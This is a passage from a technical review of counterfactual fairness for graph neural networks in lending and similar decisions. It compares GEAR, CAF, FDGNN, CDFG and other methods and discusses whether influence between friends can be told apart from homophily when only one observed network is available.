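American credit regulation has moved the other way. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to stop using disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. It means that a lender that scored people by their friends' savings would not be liable under the Act merely because the practice disadvantaged one race.

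### Friends as evidence

The opposing argument is that some effects of other people are real and relevant. One thousand of Ana's five thousand dollars came to her through her friends' advantages, but she can still use it to repay a loan. Dai and colleagues mention that the experiences of friends and family may influence how people repay. A lender that ignores these effects will misjudge some applicants.

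An applicant with the same U as Ana, but with S = 1 and only friends with S = 1, would have savings of 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, twice Ana's. Graph counterfactual fairness requires the lender to treat the two alike. If repayment depends on savings, Ana is more likely to default, which would harm her as well as the lender.

How much information each requirement removes depends on the population. Suppose the lender wants its score to match X exactly, because savings alone determine who can repay. Half of all people have S = 0, split equally between m = 0 and m = 0.5. The other half have S = 1, split equally between m = 0.5 and m = 1. U has the same distribution in all four groups, and friendships do not respond to changes in S. S and m then add 0, 2, 4 or 6 to U, each for a quarter of the population. The table gives the most accurate score that each requirement permits and its root mean squared error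 in thousands of dollars.

| Requirement | Most accurate permitted score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | X | 0 |
| Self-fairness | U, plus 0, 3 or 6 depending on m | 0.71 |
| Peer-fairness | U, plus 1 or 5 depending on S | 1.00 |
| Same average if everyone has S = 0 or S = 1 | U + 3 if S and m are both 0 or both 1, otherwise X | 2.12 |
| Graph counterfactual fairness | U + 3 | 2.24 |

Self-fairness appears to sacrifice little accuracy, mainly because it lets the lender guess a person's race from her friends' race. Everyone with m = 0 has S = 0, and everyone with m = 1 has S = 1, so the score equals X for half the population. Average savings differ by 4 between the two groups, and average self-fair scores still differ by 3. A lender that wanted to discriminate could comply with self-fairness and lose little.

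This loophole closes if a person's S affects who their friends are. Let m = 0.5S + V, where V is 0 or 0.5 and stands for everything else that affects whom a person meets. The population is the same as before, but changing a person's S now changes m, so a self-fair score may use only U and V. Its error rises to 2.00, and the average difference between the groups disappears. In this example, changing the assumption about how people make friends nearly triples the error added by requiring self-fairness.

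Comparing the two uniform worlds reduces accuracy nearly as much as graph counterfactual fairness does. It still allows the score to depend on S for everyone with m = 0.5, so it is a poor choice for this population.

The ranking would be different if the true outcome depended only on U, as in the red-car example, where only a driver's aggressiveness affected the cost of claims. The strictest requirement would then not reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues' artificial network is close to this case. Its labels depend partly on the share of people with S = 1 in a person's neighbourhood, so a perfectly accurate predictor would violate graph counterfactual fairness. But that share can add at most 0.5 to the quantity that decides the label, while a person's 50 background variables typically move it by about 7, if their weights come from a standard normal distribution. Ma and colleagues' method for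 meeting their criterion was as accurate on this network as an ordinary graph network (71.8% against 71.2%). Because neighbours matter so little here, this result is weak evidence that the criterion would reduce accuracy only slightly where they matter more.

The stricter requirements also need more data. To compute Ana's U, the lender must know her friends' race as well as hers, and the friends never applied for a loan.

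Neither argument about neighbours supports a single rule for every case. The company learned nothing about Nikolova's own conduct from her neighbours, whereas the money Ana's friends helped her save is in her account. A path-specific criterion, which forbids only some causal routes, can reflect this difference. Suppose that of the 4m in Ana's equation, 3m comes from money and job tips that friends pass on, and m comes from employers who dislike her friends' group. A lender that accepts the first route but rejects the second, along with any effect of her own S, would use X − 2S − m, which gives Ana 4.75. Her score would still be higher if more of her friends had S = 1, but only because she would have received more help. The lender would need separate evidence for the 3 and the 1, since it can estimate only their sum from savings data.

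Such evidence can't settle whether help from friends should count, which is a moral question. One may think that Ana has less help available because her group was excluded from good jobs, and that a lender should not pass the disadvantage on. The review *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (2022) states that using social network data in credit scoring has been shown to produce discriminatory decisions, and cites the 2016 paper by Wei and colleagues described at the start. But the 2016 paper gives a mathematical argument for how such decisions can arise, and does not measure how often they do.

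### Changing the policy instead of the prediction

A better prediction does not remove the disadvantage itself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, therefore consider how to distribute help, such as housing subsidies or teachers, when helping one person also affects others.

In one example, a city can pay for one of two people to move to a neighbourhood with good transport links. The subsidy raises the recipient's income by $100,000 over ten years, plus another $50,000 if the recipient belongs to the majority, because employers discriminate against the minority. There is also interference, because if the majority person moves away, property prices fall in the old neighbourhood and the minority person who stays loses $10,000.

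Subsidising the majority person adds 150 − 10 = 140 thousand dollars to total income, and subsidising the minority person adds 100. A city that maximises the total will choose the majority person, who gains because of discrimination, and will leave the minority person worse off than before. (Kusner and colleagues make this choice depend on the two people's qualifications, but in their equation these add the same amount to the total either way.)

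They prevent this by limiting how much anyone may gain from their own group membership:

E[Y_i(s_i, z) | record] − E[Y_i(s′, z) | record] < τ

Y_i is the income of person i, z lists who receives help, s_i is the person's actual group, and s′ is the other group. With the subsidy, the majority person earns 50 more than a minority person would have earned in the same position. Any limit τ of 50 or less rules out giving the subsidy to the majority person, so it goes to the minority person. Total income is then 40 lower than it could have been.

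The formula changes only one person's own attribute, as self-fairness does. The $10,000 loss by itself would not count as unfair under this formula, since a majority person who stayed behind would have lost the same amount. Neighbours matter in this framework because of the help they receive, and their group membership stays fixed.

Kusner and colleagues applied the method to 345 high schools in New York. They imagined a government that could pay for 25 calculus teachers and wanted more students to take college entrance exams. Students can sometimes attend classes at nearby schools, so a teacher at one school also benefits its neighbours. The researchers classified each school as black, Hispanic or white by its largest group of students. With no limit on privilege, the method assigned all 25 teachers to white schools. With a strict limit, it assigned them to black and Hispanic schools that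 the model predicted would benefit for reasons other than race. No teachers were actually sent, so these benefits are only predictions from a model fitted to existing schools.

In *COPF*, Li and Zou (2026) study platforms that suggest new contacts to their users. Their counterfactual changes whether the platform shows a suggestion, not anyone's race. They define the benefit of showing a suggestion as the chance that a link forms if the platform shows it minus the chance if it doesn't. Their main measure of unfairness is the largest gap in average benefit between groups. A platform could close this gap by making its suggestions useless to everyone, so they also set a minimum benefit for each group.

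A platform can carry out this intervention and measure the result, for example by showing some suggestions at random, whereas nobody can reassign a user's race. But even if average benefits are equal, Ana cannot tell whether the platform would have treated her differently had she belonged to the other group. Interference also remains a problem, because one suggestion may affect whether another leads to a link. Li and Zou assume that such effects stay local and limited.

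Auditors of a system that suggests people to follow must decide whose attribute counts. Each suggestion involves the user who sees it and the person it recommends, and an audit can group suggestions by the attribute S of either. Suppose users follow 40% of recommended people with S = 1 and 20% of those with S = 0, regardless of the user's own S, and links never form without a suggestion. If all users see the same mix of people, there is a gap in follow rates of 20 percentage points between groups of recommended people but none between groups of users.

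## How are counterfactual versions of a network produced?

To apply the requirements in the previous section, a developer needs to know what a network would have looked like if some people's sensitive attributes had been different, which nobody can observe. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of getting a substitute. Flipping changes only the recorded S, as NIFTY does. Modelling also estimates how the features and links would have changed. Searching finds a real person in the data who resembles the original but has a different S.

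### Generating altered networks

Ma and colleagues defined graph counterfactual fairness and proposed a modelling method for it called GEAR. They assume that nothing in the data causes the sensitive attribute S, and that S may affect people's features, links and labels. GEAR first trains a generator to produce altered networks, then trains an encoder to give each person nearly the same embedding in the actual and altered networks.

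A causal model of a whole network would be very large, so GEAR cuts out a small subgraph for each person. The subgraph contains the 20 people, including herself, with the highest personalised PageRank scores. To see what these scores measure, imagine a walker who starts at Ana. At each step the walker returns to Ana with probability α and otherwise follows a random link. A person's score is the share of time the walker spends there, or in matrix form

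R = α(I − (1 − α)Ā)⁻¹

where Ā is the adjacency matrix with each column divided by its sum. (Ma and colleagues print the formula without the inverse, which would give direct neighbours negative scores.) With α = 0.2, the walker spends 56% of the time at Ana and 11% at each of her four friends. In the bail network, the average defendant has more than 30 neighbours, so a 20-person subgraph leaves out many of them.

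The generator is a graph variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the subgraph into an embedding h for each person, and its decoder reconstructs the features and links from these embeddings and everyone's S. "Variational" means that the encoder outputs a probability distribution for each embedding instead of a single vector. Training minimises

L_r = reconstruction error + KL(q, p)

The second term measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard normal distribution p.

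These parts correspond to Pearl's three steps. The encoder performs abduction, with h standing in for the background variables U. Changing the S values given to the decoder is the action, and running the decoder is the prediction. In the previous section's savings equation, X = U + 2S + 4m, an ideal generator would infer that Ana's U is 4. If her S became 1 and her friendships stayed the same, the generator would raise her savings from $5,000 to $7,000 and each friend's savings by $4,000.

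Accurate reconstruction alone doesn't ensure this. If h simply stored Ana's savings of 5, the decoder could copy them and ignore S. The reconstruction would be perfect, but changing S would have no effect. GEAR therefore adds an adversary, a second network that receives the embeddings and predicts the average S in the subgraph, to the nearest of four ranges. The generator's full loss is

L_a = L_r + βL_d

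where L_d is higher when the adversary predicts better, and β is 10. The two networks take turns: the adversary learns to predict the average S, and the generator learns embeddings that make this harder. Embeddings that store savings would give the adversary a clue, because savings depend on S.

The generator may be wrong even if the adversary learns nothing. Models A and B fit the same savings data, and U was independent of S in both, yet they implied different counterfactuals for the same person. Checking only for independence can't show which model is right. *Counterfactual Fairness on Graphs* similarly criticises earlier generators for assuming oversimplified causal relationships and for relying on models that the data often cannot determine. It proposes a generator that allows for hidden causes of both features and links.

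### Training on the altered networks

GEAR makes two kinds of altered subgraph for each person. Self-perturbation changes that person's own sensitive attribute, S. Neighbour-perturbation gives random values of S to the other 19 people in the subgraph. There are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible assignments, and GEAR samples two of them.

If every assignment is equally likely, 98% of the samples give S = 1 to between 5 and 14 of the 19 people. Many real neighbourhoods are less evenly mixed. In the credit-default data, 91% of people belong to the same age group, so most people's neighbours are nearly all in that group too. The samples given to the encoder would almost never include a neighbourhood that has switched from one group to the other, the kind of change that mattered in Nikolova's case.

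A new encoder then computes the person's embedding z in the actual subgraph, z_self in the self-perturbed one, and z_nbr, which combines her embeddings from the two neighbour-perturbed ones. Its loss is

L = L_p + λ[(1 − λ_s) d(z, z_self) + λ_s d(z, z_nbr)] + μ|θ|²

L_p is the prediction error, d is a distance such as the cosine distance, and both are averages over people. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The experiments used λ = 0.6 and λ_s = 0.4, so a person's own attribute counted somewhat more than her neighbours'.

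If z_nbr is a plain average, opposite changes can cancel. Suppose Ana's original embedding is (1, 1) and her embeddings in the two sampled neighbourhoods are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1), so the loss is zero even though both sampled embeddings are far from the original. Comparing each sample with the original separately would avoid this.

### GEAR's results

Ma and colleagues ran the previous section's test on an artificial network of 2,000 people and on the bail and credit-default data. In this test, nobody, a random half or everybody has S = 1. The table gives the percentage of predicted labels that changed, averaged over ten runs.

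| Method | Artificial | Bail | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 10.1 | 13.2 | 4.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 17.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| NIFTY with GCN | 20.8 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 14.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GEAR | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GEAR with flips instead of the generator | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| GEAR with no altered subgraphs | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

GEAR had the lowest score on all three networks, and its predictions stayed accurate. On the bail data it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.4% for GraphSAGE and 82.3% for the better NIFTY version.

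However, the last two rows suggest that the generator contributes little to the improvement. Replacing it with plain attribute flips worsened the result by only 0.4 percentage points on the artificial and bail data, and 0.3 on the credit-default data. Even when GEAR trained on no altered subgraphs, it changed only 1.2% of predictions on the artificial network, compared with 10.1% and 17.2% for the ordinary networks. Something else in its design, perhaps the small subgraphs, must account for most of the improvement.

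The artificial network is the better test because its true causal model is known. In that model, S shifts each of 25 features by the same amount for everyone, so a person's counterfactual features are easy to calculate. The test is less informative about links, because 58% of them join people with the same S, only slightly more than the 52% expected from random pairing.

For the bail and credit-default data, the test relied on Ma and colleagues' own fitted model. To change a person's S, it shifts her features by the average difference between the groups:

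new x = x + E[X | S = new value] − E[X | S = old value]

This formula attributes the whole difference between the groups to a person's own S. In the population from the previous section's accuracy table, the groups' average savings differ by 4, of which 2 comes directly from a person's own S and 2 from having different friends. The formula would therefore raise Ana's savings from 5 to 9 if her S changed, but with her friendships fixed, they would rise only to 7. If only her friends' S changed, the formula would leave her savings at 5.

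The fitted model then calculates the probability of each link from how similar two people's altered features are and whether they share S. It does not use whether the two people are actually linked, so the abduction step is missing for links. Ma and colleagues write that other causal models gave generally consistent results, but they report only this one. The scores on real data show that GEAR's predictions barely respond to the changes this model simulates, but not how they would respond to the changes a different S would really have caused.

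### Searching for real counterparts

In *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) object that a generator has no real counterfactuals to learn from and can easily produce unrealistic ones. Their method, CAF, uses real people as counterfactuals instead. If a college rejected a woman, for example, CAF would compare her with men of similar background.

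CAF rests on this causal graph:

S → E → G ← C → Y

G stands for a person's features and local links. The "environment" E contains what the sensitive attribute S determines, such as height if S is sex, and the "content" C contains what determines the label Y. CAF splits each embedding h into two halves, c to represent C and e to represent E, and predicts Y from c alone.

For each person i, the program searches for the people j who minimise

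|h_i − h_j|²  subject to  y_j = y_i and s_j ≠ s_i

For each person, the method finds the ten people with the most similar embeddings among those who have the same label but the other value of S. It repeats this search every ten rounds of training. Many people in the data have no known label, so a network trained beforehand predicts their labels.

The loss pulls each person's c towards the c of these matches. A second search finds people with the same S and a different label, and the loss pulls the person's e towards theirs. Two further terms keep c and e at right angles and make h useful for reconstructing the links. CAF relies on the matches to remove S from c, because keeping c and e at right angles is not enough. For example, the vectors (S, 0) and (0, S) are at right angles, but both record S.

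The red-car example shows why the label helps. The calm driver with S = 1 has a car preference of X = 1. The driver with S = 0 and the same preference is aggressive, so matching on X alone would pair drivers with different temperaments. Their yearly costs are $200 and $600, so the same-label rule excludes this match. It instead selects the calm driver with S = 0 and X = 0, who is exactly what the first driver would have been with S = 0.

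A label with only two values helps less. For example, if an applicant with S = 1 and savings of 3 repaid her loan, the model X = S + U gives her a U of 2, so with S = 0 she would have had savings of 2. But the most similar person with S = 0 who also repaid may well have savings of 3, and therefore a U of 3. This match has the same record that an attribute flip would produce. CAF compares embeddings rather than raw features, but the embeddings include e, which is supposed to contain the effects of S. Close matches may therefore share those effects when they should differ in them.

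Searching also can't separate a change in a person's own attribute from changes in her neighbours'. The rule requires only that the match have a different S, so the match's friends may have any attributes. GEAR can change the attributes of Ana's friends without changing hers, which CAF cannot do.

Guo and colleagues tested the quality of the matches on an artificial network of 2,000 people. They calculated each person's true counterfactual by changing S and keeping all the random influences fixed, then compared its embedding with that of each method's substitute. CAF's substitutes were closer to the true counterfactuals than those of NIFTY and GEAR, but the network followed CAF's own causal graph, so the test favoured CAF. Guo and colleagues conclude that all the methods still have room to improve.

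When everyone's S was changed at once on the same network, an ordinary GraphSAGE model changed 11.8% of its predictions and CAF changed 7.1%. Without the loss terms based on matches, CAF changed 10.4%, so the matches contribute to the reduction. Some of CAF's predictions still depended on S even though the data satisfied its assumptions.

CAF was also more accurate than GraphSAGE on this network, with an F1 of 94.6% against 86.9%. S has no effect on the label there, so ignoring it does not reduce accuracy. On the three real datasets, Guo and colleagues measured only group fairness. CAF's parity gap on the bail data was 2.3 points, compared with 8.6 for GraphSAGE and 5.8 for GEAR.

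### When the labels are biased

CAF's causal graph has no path from S to the label, which implies that the groups have the same proportion of each label, but the proportions differ in the data. The next table uses counts from *Causality-Inspired Disentanglement for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Positive labels, S = 0 | Positive labels, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
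| German credit | 72.3% | 64.8% |
| Bail | 41.4% | 33.9% |
| Credit default | 78.4% | 72.8% |

These differences are too large to be chance, especially in the two bigger datasets. They could arise because prejudice distorts the records or because disadvantage really makes repayment harder. Both explanations require a connection between S and the label that is missing from CAF's graph.

Biased labels also lead to wrong matches. Suppose prejudiced claims handlers add $400 to the recorded cost of every driver with S = 1. The calm driver with S = 1 now has a recorded cost of $600. Her closest match with the same label is the aggressive driver with S = 0, who also has X = 1 and a cost of $600. Training would give these two drivers similar embeddings, so the insurer would charge the calm driver as though she were aggressive, and this would look fair because the two are matched.

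In *Advancing Graph Counterfactual Fairness Through Fair Representation Learning*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2024) drew a causal graph in which S can affect the label. Their method, FDGNN, separates each embedding into a part related to S and a part unrelated to it. Both parts may contain useful information, so it removes what identifies S from the related part and keeps the rest for prediction.

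FDGNN also changes the random walk that chooses a person's subgraph, so that at each step the walker is equally likely to move to either group. Only one of Ana's four friends has S = 1. An ordinary walker at Ana moves to that friend a quarter of the time. FDGNN's walker does so half the time, and moves to each of the other three a sixth of the time. This reduces the effect of homophily, but it also gives the encoder an inaccurate picture of Ana's social circle.

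The search still requires the match to have the same recorded label, even though the causal graph treats those labels as biased. In the example with the prejudiced claims handlers, FDGNN would therefore select the same wrong driver as CAF, despite its better causal graph. *Toward fair graph neural networks via real counterfactual samples* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also combines a search for real counterparts with measures against biased labels, and changes how the neural network passes messages to reduce bias from the links.

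### Newer uses of counterfactuals

Most later methods use counterfactuals in training, but their tests only compare groups. The GEAR experiments show why that is not enough. On the artificial network, FairGNN had the smallest parity gap, at 4.2 points, yet 67.8% of its predictions changed when Ma and colleagues altered people's attributes. GEAR's gap was 6.4 points, slightly larger than that of an ordinary GCN, but only 0.2% of its predictions changed.

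Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method, CDFG, gives everyone in the network a random value of the sensitive attribute S and keeps their other features unchanged. It then discards all the links and joins each person to the few others with the most similar features. Joining each person to three others worked best for the German and credit-default data, and six worked best for the bail data. People have far more links than this in the original networks, so the altered network differs from the real one by far more than the effects of changing S.

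CDFG next compares each person's embeddings in the two networks. Its loss makes each coordinate match across the networks and keeps different coordinates uncorrelated. A trainable mask then selects half of the coordinates to predict the label, and the other half are trained to predict S.

In the method's causal graph, sensitive factors influence both features and links, but the altered data change only the links and S itself. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the factors behind the label are independent of the sensitive ones. They derive this from the principle that the mechanisms in a causal system do not influence one another. This principle applies to the equations, not to the values of the variables. In the savings model, the equation for savings does not affect how people come to have S = 0 or S = 1, but savings still depend on S. Their own label counts, in the table above, are also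 evidence against the assumption.

CDFG had the smallest gaps between groups on all three datasets. But on the German and credit-default data, its accuracy and F1 were almost exactly what a lender would get by approving everyone. The bail result is more convincing, with accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 87.4% for GraphSAGE, and a drop in the parity gap from 8.1 to 0.5 points. Rebuilding the links seems to matter, since the gap was 2.0 points with attribute flips alone and 1.4 points without any altered data, although results varied too much between runs to be sure of this difference. None of these experiments measured whether anyone's prediction would change with a different S.

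Wo and colleagues' method, Fair-ICD, alters a person's neighbours rather than the person. If a neighbour has the same value of S as the person, Fair-ICD replaces that neighbour with the most similar person who has the other value. Three of Ana's four friends have S = 0, as she does. Fair-ICD would replace them with similar people who have S = 1, so all four of her neighbours would have S = 1. The method is meant to offset the original segregation, not to show what the network would have been without it.

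A small neural network then learns to predict the average features of these new neighbours from a person's own features. Fair-ICD adds the predicted averages to the person's features and runs an ordinary graph network on the original links, with an adversary that discourages outputs that reveal S. Ana's savings stay at 5, although the equation above would make them 8 if all her friends had S = 1. The method therefore assumes that neighbours affect the model's input for a person but not her actual circumstances.

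Wo and colleagues tested Fair-ICD on Pokec-n, a Slovak social network of 66,569 people where S is the user's region. The number of people with no neighbour from the other region fell from 46,134 to 8,183. With a GCN, the parity gap fell from 3.8 to 0.7 points and accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.1%. This is a good result for group fairness on real friendships, but it comes from only one dataset.

In FairSNR, a method from 2026, the counterfactual isn't about S at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, assume that S affects features, links and embeddings, and through them the prediction. But they alter only the embedding. An extra network adds a vector to a person's embedding c to produce a different embedding c̄, at least a set distance away. They then ask whether c is both sufficient and necessary for the label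 y, meaning that the label would be y with c and something else with c̄. Under two assumptions, the probability of this is

P(Y = y | C = c) − P(Y = y | C = c̄)

If 90% of people with embedding c repay and 30% of people with c̄ do, the probability that a person would repay with c but not with c̄ is 60%. This assumes that no hidden factor affects both the embedding and the label, which is doubtful in lending, where family background could affect both a person's recorded features and her ability to repay. It also assumes that changing the embedding from c̄ to c never stops anyone from repaying.

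According to the formulas, training rewards a prediction that changes when the embedding moves from c to c̄, but the caption of the paper's overview diagram describes a penalty on the difference between the two predictions. Either way, this part of the method concerns how predictions depend on embeddings. FairSNR removes S with a separate adversary, much as FairGNN does.

Liu and colleagues measured demographic parity and equality of opportunity on four datasets. On Pokec-n, FairSNR had a parity gap of 1.1 points, compared with 7.2 for a GCN, and a higher AUROC (77.3% against 74.9%). A competing method had a smaller gap in equality of opportunity on this dataset (1.0 against 1.7), although Liu and colleagues write that FairSNR consistently had the smallest disparities. These results don't show that FairSNR's predictions are counterfactually fair, because that would require a test that changes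 S.

### When nobody knows the sensitive attribute

All of these methods need S during training, and lenders often don't have it. *Counterfacual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks with Limited and Privacy Protected Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers networks in which only some people disclose S. Its method trains an estimator on those people, uses it to fill in the missing values, and then generates counterfactuals. A second version randomly perturbs the disclosed values to protect privacy and corrects for this noise when training the estimator. If the estimator gets someone's S wrong, the "altered" copy may contain her true S, so training on it would not test any change.

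Fairwos, whose theorem appears in an earlier section, doesn't use recorded values of S. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* replaces S with "pseudo-sensitive attributes", the outputs of a network trained to predict the label from the features and links. For each of these attributes, Fairwos searches for people with the same label but a different value of the attribute, then makes their embeddings more similar. But a network trained to predict repayment will mostly extract information about repayment. Some of that information may be a proxy for race and some may be a good reason to approve a loan, and the method can't distinguish the two without data on race.

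Fairwos gives each pseudo-sensitive attribute a weight, with the stated aim of giving larger weights to attributes that influence the embeddings more, but its formula gives those attributes smaller weights. For example, if the distances for two attributes are 0.1 and 0.9 and the setting that scales them is 1, the first attribute gets a weight of 0.7 and the second gets 0.3, even though the first has less influence.

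The method still reduced some gaps between groups. In the data on professional basketball players, with nationality as S, a GCN's parity gap fell from 28.3 to 10.2 points, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.2%. In the Twitter data on psychologists and computer scientists, with gender as S, the gap fell only from 28.6 to 25.2. The researchers used the real S to measure these gaps, but did not test any counterfactuals in which S changed.

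## Can the effect of a sensitive attribute be estimated from one observed network?

Generating an altered network requires an equation such as X = U + 2S + 4m, where X is a person's savings in thousands of dollars and m is the share of her friends with S = 1. In the examples so far, the coefficients 2 and 4 were given. A lender would have to estimate them, usually from a single network, and the data alone may not show whether friends' attributes affect savings at all.

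### Influence or similarity?

People whose friends mostly have S = 1 may be richer because those friends helped them. They may also have met those friends for a reason that makes people richer anyway. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with the question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump because his friend Joey inspired him. Or they might have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind that love also makes them both jump. Or they might both be on a bridge that is falling down. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

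Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data cannot in general separate influence from latent homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others who share a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends, and people tend to befriend those who are about as thrill-seeking as they are. Joey's past behaviour is then evidence of how thrill-seeking both he and Ian are, and Ian's thrill-seeking affects what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Controlling for Ian's past behaviour doesn't remove the problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear.

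The same thing can happen with a friend's S. Suppose there are two schools, everyone has four friends from their own school, and nobody recorded which school each person went to. Each person has one friend with S = 1 at the poorer school and three at the richer one. People with S = 0 have savings of 3 if they went to the poorer school and 5 if they went to the richer one, and having S = 1 adds 2 at either school.

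Two explanations fit these data exactly. Friends may influence savings, with X = 2 + 2S + 4m. Or friends may have no influence, with X = U + 2S, where U is family wealth. In that case, U is 3 at the poorer school and 5 at the richer one, because which school people attended depended on their family's wealth. The next table shows what each explanation implies for someone with S = 0 from the poorer school if all four of her friends had S = 1.

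| | Now | If friends influence savings | If only family wealth matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings X | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Score X − 2S | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Score X − 2S − 4m | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Each score is fair under one explanation and unfair under the other. A lender that corrects for an influence that doesn't exist would penalise people for having friends with S = 1.

The estimated effect of a person's own S can be wrong too. Shalizi and Thomas show that when a behaviour spreads between friends, a trait that influences who becomes friends can strongly predict the behaviour without affecting it. If saving habits spread this way and friends tend to have the same S, savings may come to differ between groups with different S even though S has no effect on anyone's savings.

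One remedy is to record either all the traits that affect the outcome or all those that affect who becomes friends. Shalizi and Thomas point out that latent homophily could still explain part of the apparent influence in a study of an online service that accounted for 46 characteristics of each user. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls it highly unlikely that available network data include enough of these traits. It gives the example of two students who became friends because both had recently been injured, and whose weight then changed because of their injuries. Friends also tend to share surroundings, which can affect them both.

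A stronger statistical link in one direction of a one-sided friendship doesn't prove influence either. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mostly from Joey to Ian and make the link stronger in that direction. But Shalizi and Thomas found such an asymmetry in a simulated network with homophily and no influence. It can arise when the people named as friends differ systematically in the hidden trait from the people who name them.

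### Effects within separate groups

Statisticians have made more progress where people fall into separate blocks, such as households, and affect only others in their own block. Ogburn and VanderWeele review Hudgens and Halloran's 2008 framework for this case. The framework distinguishes several effects, which one can calculate for Ana from the original savings equation. She has S = 0, and one of her four friends has S = 1.

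- The unit-level effect changes only her own S to 1 and adds 2 to her savings.
- The spillover effect changes only her friends' S, so that all four have S = 1, and adds 3.
- The total effect makes both changes and adds 5.

Hudgens and Halloran showed that the total effect is always the sum of the unit-level effect and the effect of the friends' attributes, if one measures the unit-level effect with the friends' attributes already changed.

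Averages of these effects are identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, if three conditions hold. The savings people actually have must equal their potential savings under the block's actual attributes. Among blocks with the same recorded background, the attributes must be unrelated to potential savings. Every combination of attributes being compared must have some chance of occurring in blocks of each background. This last condition, called positivity, fails in the example of the two schools. Everyone at a school has the same m, so the lender couldn't compare people from one school with different values of m, even if it learned who went where.

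The analyst may need data on other people's backgrounds as well as Ana's. Suppose the family wealth of Ana's friend is related to the friend's S and also affects Ana's savings, perhaps because the friend can lend her money. Ogburn and VanderWeele show that the analyst then has to control for both families' wealth to avoid mistaking the effect of the friend's family wealth for an effect of the friend's S.

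A single network also provides less evidence than the same number of unconnected people would. Ogburn and VanderWeele note that the effective sample size is the number of independent blocks. If 1,000 people live in 50 isolated villages, the lender has 50 observations, but it has only one if anyone in the network can affect anyone else. Knowing which people have no ties to each other helps because it limits who can affect whom, but the lender still has to assume that influence stops after a certain number of steps.

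Exposure mappings, which reduce everyone else's attributes to a summary such as m, make this kind of assumption explicit. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) uses them to analyse randomised experiments in which the mapping is known. Suppose researchers flip a coin to decide who receives a treatment, and exposure means having at least one treated friend. Someone with one friend has a 1/2 chance of exposure, and someone with four friends has a 15/16 chance. The researchers can calculate these probabilities from the design and correct for the fact that people with more friends are more likely to be exposed. A lender can't do the same for race or sex, because they aren't randomly assigned with known probabilities.

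### One equation for many kinds of neighbourhood

Dai and colleagues set out conditions under which one network is enough to estimate the effect of changing everyone's S at once. They start from a network structural causal model, which consists of a network, background variables, observed variables, and equations that may contain other people's variables. For a feature x of person i, the equation is

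x_i = f(s_i, {s_j : j is within k steps of i}, u_i)

The function f takes more inputs for a person with four friends than for a person with one, so in effect the two follow different equations. Pearl's rules for calculating the results of interventions from observed data require everyone to share the same equation. Two conditions make a shared equation possible again.

The conditions use a colour to describe each person's position in the network. Everyone starts with the same colour. In each round, two people keep the same colour only if they already shared one and their neighbours have the same colours in the same numbers. In Ana's network, the first round separates Ana, who has four neighbours, from her friends, who have one each. In a larger network, the second round would separate a person whose only friend has four friends from a person whose only friend has two. The colours are computed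 from the links alone, without using anyone's S.

The first condition, Decomposability, is that influence works in two stages:

a = g(s, c)

x = f(a, u)

Here s stands for the S values of the person and the neighbours, c is the colour, and a summarises their combined effect. The savings equation satisfies this condition, with a = 2S + 4m and x = a + u. The condition fails if a best friend matters more than an acquaintance, because the links do not record which neighbour is the best friend.

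The second condition, Graph Independence, is that background factors u are unrelated to colour. It fails if outgoing people have more friends and also earn more for reasons unconnected with those friends.

### The adjustment formula

Under these conditions, Dai and colleagues prove that one can find the distribution of x if everyone had S = s by adjusting for colour:

P(x | do(everyone's S = s)) = Σ P(c) P(x | own and neighbours' S = s, colour c)

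The formula sums over all colours. For each colour, it takes the people who are already in a neighbourhood where everyone has S = s and weights them by how common that colour is in the whole network.

For example, suppose that having S = 1 adds 2 to a person's savings, each friend with S = 1 adds 1, and U adds 2 on average. Half of all people have one friend and the other half have four. If everyone had S = 1, average savings would be 5 for people with one friend and 8 for people with four, or 6.5 overall. If everyone had S = 0, the average would be 2, so the effect is 4.5.

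Now suppose a fair coin flip determines each person's actual value of S. The chance that a person and all their friends have S = 1 is 1/4 with one friend but only 1/32 with four. People in neighbourhoods where everyone has S = 1 therefore have average savings of about 5.3, because eight ninths of them have one friend. Comparing them directly with people in neighbourhoods where everyone has S = 0 gives an effect of only 3.3. The formula gives the two colours equal weight and recovers the effect of 4.5.

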